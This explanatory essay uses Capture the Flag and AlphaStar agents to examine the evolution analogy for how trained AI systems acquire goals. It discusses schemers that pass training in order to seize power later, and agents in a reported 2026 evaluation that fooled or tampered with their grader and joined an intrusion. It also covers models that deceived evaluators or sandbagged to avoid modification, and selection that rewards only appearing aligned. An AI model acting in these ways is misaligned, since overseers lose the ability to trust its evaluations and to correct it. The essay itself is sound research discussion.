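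Before reinforcement learning begins, language models have already been trained on a lot of text about rewards and about AI systems that seek them. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen reasoning about reward that is already there, which could not happen in the Capture the Flag agents because they began with random networks. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed how this kind of earlier training would affect his argument.

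## What the cases show about how trained systems acquire goals

The Capture the Flag agents started with random networks, so any goals they acquired must have come from their training. This makes them a simpler case than language models in the debate about whether machine learning tends to produce agents with goals of their own. Many people in that debate rely on an analogy with biological evolution, which, like the training of these agents, combines slow selection with faster learning by individuals.

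### Hunger and the reward for picking up a flag

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives a recent version of the analogy. Evolution favoured humans who left more offspring, but people pursue pleasure, love and curiosity, and they use contraception. A taste for sweet food helped our ancestors find scarce nutrition and now makes people overweight. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* similarly compares hunger with preferences that developers did not intend an AI to have. Applied to trained systems in general, the argument runs:

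1. Selection for one outcome favours learners that respond strongly to things that usually lead to it, as food usually leads to survival.
2. The learners come to value these things for their own sake.
3. When circumstances change, these things may stop leading to the outcome, but the learners still pursue them.
4. Selection for good performance will therefore probably produce systems with goals other than good performance.

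The event weights fit step 1, because selection on wins kept rewards for pick-ups and tags. Winning was not on the list of events, so a reward for it could not gain weight. In Liu and colleagues' football experiments, a reward for winning did gain weight.

Capture the Flag provides no evidence for step 2. The reward weights were part of the training program, and nobody has shown that the agents' networks valued flags or tags. The agents that collected useless keys in Langosco and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for steps 2 and 3, although they may only have had a habit of collecting keys. Those agents learned from a fixed reward, so this kind of mistake can happen without an outer loop that evolves rewards.

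Hunger also has to do more than an event weight, because it must work for every baby, and babies inherit none of what their parents learned. An event weight only had to suit the network that PBT copied along with it. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls evolution "Lamarckian" when individuals pass on what they have learned. In its mathematical model, Lamarckian evolution adapts faster than Darwinian evolution if learning is effective enough. Passing on learned skills also let PBT phase out a reward. The weight on pick-ups could be large while the agents were beginners and shrink once they were skilled, because no later agent had to start from nothing.

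### How much of the design came from selection

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, rejects evolution as an analogy for how people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he divides the analogy into three claims: an automated outer search will find an inner algorithm, the search will do most of the design work, and the inner algorithm will be intelligent without further help from the search. He doubts that all three will be true of AGI. In his view, a search that only tunes some settings in a human-written program has not done the design work. He cites AlphaStar, whose learning algorithm was written by people except perhaps for the values of some settings.

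PBT was a search of this modest kind, because it adjusted only training settings and thirteen numbers in a table that anyone could read. Reinforcement learning determined much more of the design. Nobody wrote the agents' preferred routes or the neuron that responds when a teammate has the flag. Byrnes's argument is about whether a search will discover new learning algorithms, and it does not settle whether ordinary training can produce a policy with goals that nobody chose. He expects serious problems of that sort even if people design the learning algorithm.

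Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the code engineers write for training, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training itself. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he treats innate drives, such as eating when hungry, as the brain's reward function. In this comparison, hunger corresponds to the event weights, and what a person comes to want corresponds to what the policy has learned.

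He also points out that much can depend on this small part of the code. If programmers swap the rewards for winning and losing a board game, the program becomes an expert at losing. PBT could never make such a swap in Capture the Flag, because the researchers had fixed the signs of the rewards. Lehman (2025) similarly points out that automated searches for reinforcement learning algorithms can only find algorithms within the range that people have set. He adds that designing robust reward functions is beyond the current methods.

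### How often selection intervened

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to the analogy because evolution adjusts a species so rarely. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted jump in AI abilities that would outpace methods of controlling AI. Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one small adjustment to the species. He argues that developers could reproduce this only by building an inner learner whose reward omits what they want, giving it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process, and letting it run without intervention.

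| | Human evolution | Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|
| What the inner reward omits | Reproductive fitness | Winning the match |
| Learning updates for each outer step | About 1.2 billion | Roughly 1,400 or more |
| Outer intervention during learning | None | Stronger agents' networks replace weaker ones |
| What later learners inherit | Genes and some culture | The whole network, the event weights and the training settings |

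Capture the Flag meets only the first of Pope's conditions, and only in part, because people chose events closely related to winning. An update to a brain is not equivalent to an update to a network, but the numbers in the second row differ by a factor of more than 800,000.

Frequent intervention limits how far the internal rewards can diverge from winning. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes systems in which a slow but accurate outer measure constrains a fast inner process that may be optimizing the wrong thing. For example, a company can hire and advertise according to a mistaken theory, but it goes bankrupt if it loses enough money. Similarly, population-based training removed harmful event weights when agents using them lost too many matches.

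Selection for winning stops when training ends. Gwern quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. A person acts on drives and habits that worked in the past, and natural selection cannot correct them in the moment. Similarly, a finished Capture the Flag agent on an unfamiliar kind of map acts on habits that helped it win in training, and nothing will correct them if they now make it lose.

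Pope does not accept modern human behaviour as an example of this problem. He points out that people today learn from birth in the modern environment, rather than being raised in the ancestral one and then moved. Contraception is like a behaviour that new Capture the Flag agents might learn if researchers trained them on a different game with the old event weights. Moving an already trained agent to that game would instead test whether it keeps pursuing what it learned to pursue before. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin failed this second kind of test.

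*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that Pope goes too far when he concludes that forecasters should not cite evolution at all, because understanding one event in human history does not make the rest of evolution irrelevant. This objection is reasonable, but anyone who uses the analogy still has to identify the mechanism the two cases share. For hunger and the pick-up weight, the shared mechanism is that selection for an outcome can preserve a reward for something that leads to it.

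Others draw optimistic conclusions from the same history. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence was a great success by evolution's measure. According to *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, if the analogy holds, AI systems should be much more likely to do what they were selected for. But in Capture the Flag, "what they were selected for" could mean winning, which PBT used to compare agents, or the habits that spread, such as raiding, tagging and defending.

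A drive that differs from fitness is not necessarily bad. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes presents human social instincts as apparent proof that some reward functions produce agents that do not ruthlessly seek power.

### Strong play without reasoning

When DeepMind published the AlphaStar paper, an online commenter argued that selection had replaced strategic thought. A human player might reason that the opponent can counter a certain army and build a different one. In a league, agents that build that army lose to opponents that can counter it, and a better choice replaces it. Discarding losing strategies can therefore produce the same play as reasoning, so a strong strategy does not show that the agent reasoned.

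A made-up example shows how quickly this can work. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between an air attack, which wins 20% of the time against a certain opponent, and a ground attack, which wins 60%. Each round of training resets the share of each attack in proportion to its wins. After one round, the air attack's share is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25%

It is 10% after two rounds and under 4% after three. The policy has improved a lot without representing why air attacks fail.

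Some of AlphaStar's mistakes fit this description. According to the commenter, AlphaStar relied on a few solid plans for each race and seldom adapted them to what the opponent was doing. In one game, it trapped its own new units behind its factories, destroyed one of the buildings to make a gap, and began rebuilding it before the units could leave.

But selection needs strategies to choose from. Gwern describes a market as a "weighing machine" that can compare proposals, but someone else has to come up with them. AlphaStar got many of its strategies by imitating human players, so some of the reasoning behind its openings probably came from those players.

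The commenter's further claim that known reinforcement learning methods could never produce real causal reasoning is too strong. Byrnes argues that an algorithm that can learn a sequence of actions can learn a chain of reasoning in the same way. The Sokoban networks partly support him, since ordinary reinforcement learning gave them plans that affected their moves. Selection can replace reasoning, but that does not show that AlphaStar lacked it, because selection can also favour an agent that plans if planning helps it win.

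The idea of better agents replacing losing ones also fits Capture the Flag more closely than the published AlphaStar league, where the three main agents trained continuously and were never replaced. Each had to learn to play against hundreds of past players, which could have favoured general responses over a fixed plan, though a large collection of separate responses might also have worked.

Whether an agent reasons affects how widely it could pursue a goal. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that an AGI might seek power in dangerous ways even without full planning, by following learned rules about which actions bring reward in which situations. In StarCraft II, to take a mild example, gathering minerals helps in almost every match, so an agent could learn to do it without connecting minerals to winning. That rule would not lead the agent to acquire money or computing power, because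 neither appeared in its training. An agent that understood why resources are useful might look for new kinds of them.

### Several motives behind the same behaviour

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the "behavioral selection model" for predicting what will motivate AI systems. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, starts from the idea that training tends to keep patterns in a network that cause the behaviour it favours. Three kinds of motive could do this:

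- Fitness-seekers want to keep their influence after training, or want something that leads directly to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want long-term power and try to get through training as a means to it.
- Kludges want a mixture of things that happened to help during training.

If a schemer and a kludge both act in the way that training most favours, we cannot tell them apart from the training record. They may act very differently afterwards, when the schemer has a chance to take power and the kludge still pursues its mixture of smaller aims.

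Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of a population of agents. In a test environment that rewards only finishing the task, agents that always put the task first multiply fastest, whatever their underlying objectives, because selection acts only on what agents do.

In the summer of 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation took part in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. This could reflect a desire for high grades or a set of habits that had paid off in earlier training. Brennan and colleagues say that the observations do not establish how the agents came to behave this way. According to the follow-up on behavioural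 selection, the distinction matters because a more capable agent that wanted reward would look for new ways to get it, possibly including manipulating people, whereas an agent acting on such habits would be unlikely to succeed with strategies far outside its training.

Fewer of the model's possible goals apply to Capture the Flag. An agent's network had no information about ratings, copying or what would happen after training, so it could not learn to scheme or to seek being copied. It could have pursued reward, winning, or a kludge of separate goals involving flags, tags and safe returns to base. A kludge seems most likely, because each of these events had its own reward weight.

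Capture the Flag also had two kinds of selection, reinforcement learning on internal reward and population-level selection for winning. These could conflict, for example over whether an agent should pass up an easy tag to guard a narrow lead. The follow-up assumes that a single behaviour does best in training, but there may have been no such behaviour here. Reinforcement learning changed the network far more often, so policies probably favoured internal reward where the two conflicted.

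The follow-up acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main cause of an AI's motives, and the cultural influence AI systems may come to have on one another. Neither matters much for agents that cannot use language, so the model should suit them better than it suits language models. But its predictions about later behaviour depend on how well a system understands the consequences of its actions. An agent that cannot predict anything beyond its next raid may behave much the same whether it wants to win or only to get the flag.

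### Beyond a single match

In both games, an agent's reward ended with the match, so training gave it no incentive to care about anything that happened afterward. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains why longer-lasting goals concern safety researchers. Resources, information and better thinking would help an agent achieve almost any goal, so a rational agent has some reason to seek them. But a very capable AI system may not have to be this kind of agent.

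AlphaStar's agents gathered resources, which disappear when the match ends, and scouted for information. StarCraft II requires both, so this behavior does not show that the agents valued either for its own sake. Even an agent that delayed a certain victory to mine more minerals would not necessarily value them, because a late win is worth as much as an early one when rewards are not discounted. An agent that kept mining when this put the win at risk would be clearer evidence, but the published experiments did not include such a choice.

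*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a common argument for catastrophe. The argument is that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that such agents would probably pursue some of their values far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Some misalignment would not be surprising, since developers often reward proxies for what they want, but a catastrophe requires much more extreme misalignment. The internal rewards in Capture the Flag illustrate only the mild kind, because they differed from winning but people had built them from events that usually help a team win.

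The games also provide little evidence about whether an agent would resist a change to its reward. PBT changed the event weights many times, and the agents could not foresee or prevent this. Their policies could be slow to adjust, but slow adjustment is not resistance.

Brennan and colleagues' model shows how slowness alone can preserve a behaviour. Suppose an agent has 100 experiences of a conflict between finishing a task and following a rule. People reward it for following the rule in 80 cases and for finishing the task in the other 20. If it copies these proportions, it puts the task first 20% of the time. In a new environment that rewards only the task, this share becomes

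(20 + k) / (100 + k)

after k more experiences. It takes 60 to reach one half. An agent with 1,000 earlier experiences in the same proportions would take 600. Violations become more common well before that, since the first agent already puts the task first 36% of the time after 25 new experiences. An agent that forgets older experiences changes faster. None of this requires the agent to prefer its old behaviour or to do anything to protect it.

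Language models may resist modification as well as adjust slowly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites research in which models deceived evaluators or deliberately did badly on tests, arguably to avoid modification. To act for that reason, an agent needs some idea that people might modify it, and the game agents had no way to acquire one.

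Language models have also learned a great deal before reinforcement learning begins. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant. If this is right, much of an assistant's character comes from that text. AlphaStar is a closer comparison than Capture the Flag, because its agents first learned from human games. But those games showed only what players did, whereas text also describes what people want and why.

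The outer loop is also different for language models. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats evaluations as a form of selection, since developers use the results to decide which models' data and designs go into the next generation. PBT selected agents for winning, which was what the researchers wanted and which an agent could not fake. A language model can give the answers that an evaluation rewards without having the values that the evaluation is meant to measure. Selection on those answers could then favour models that are good at appearing aligned.
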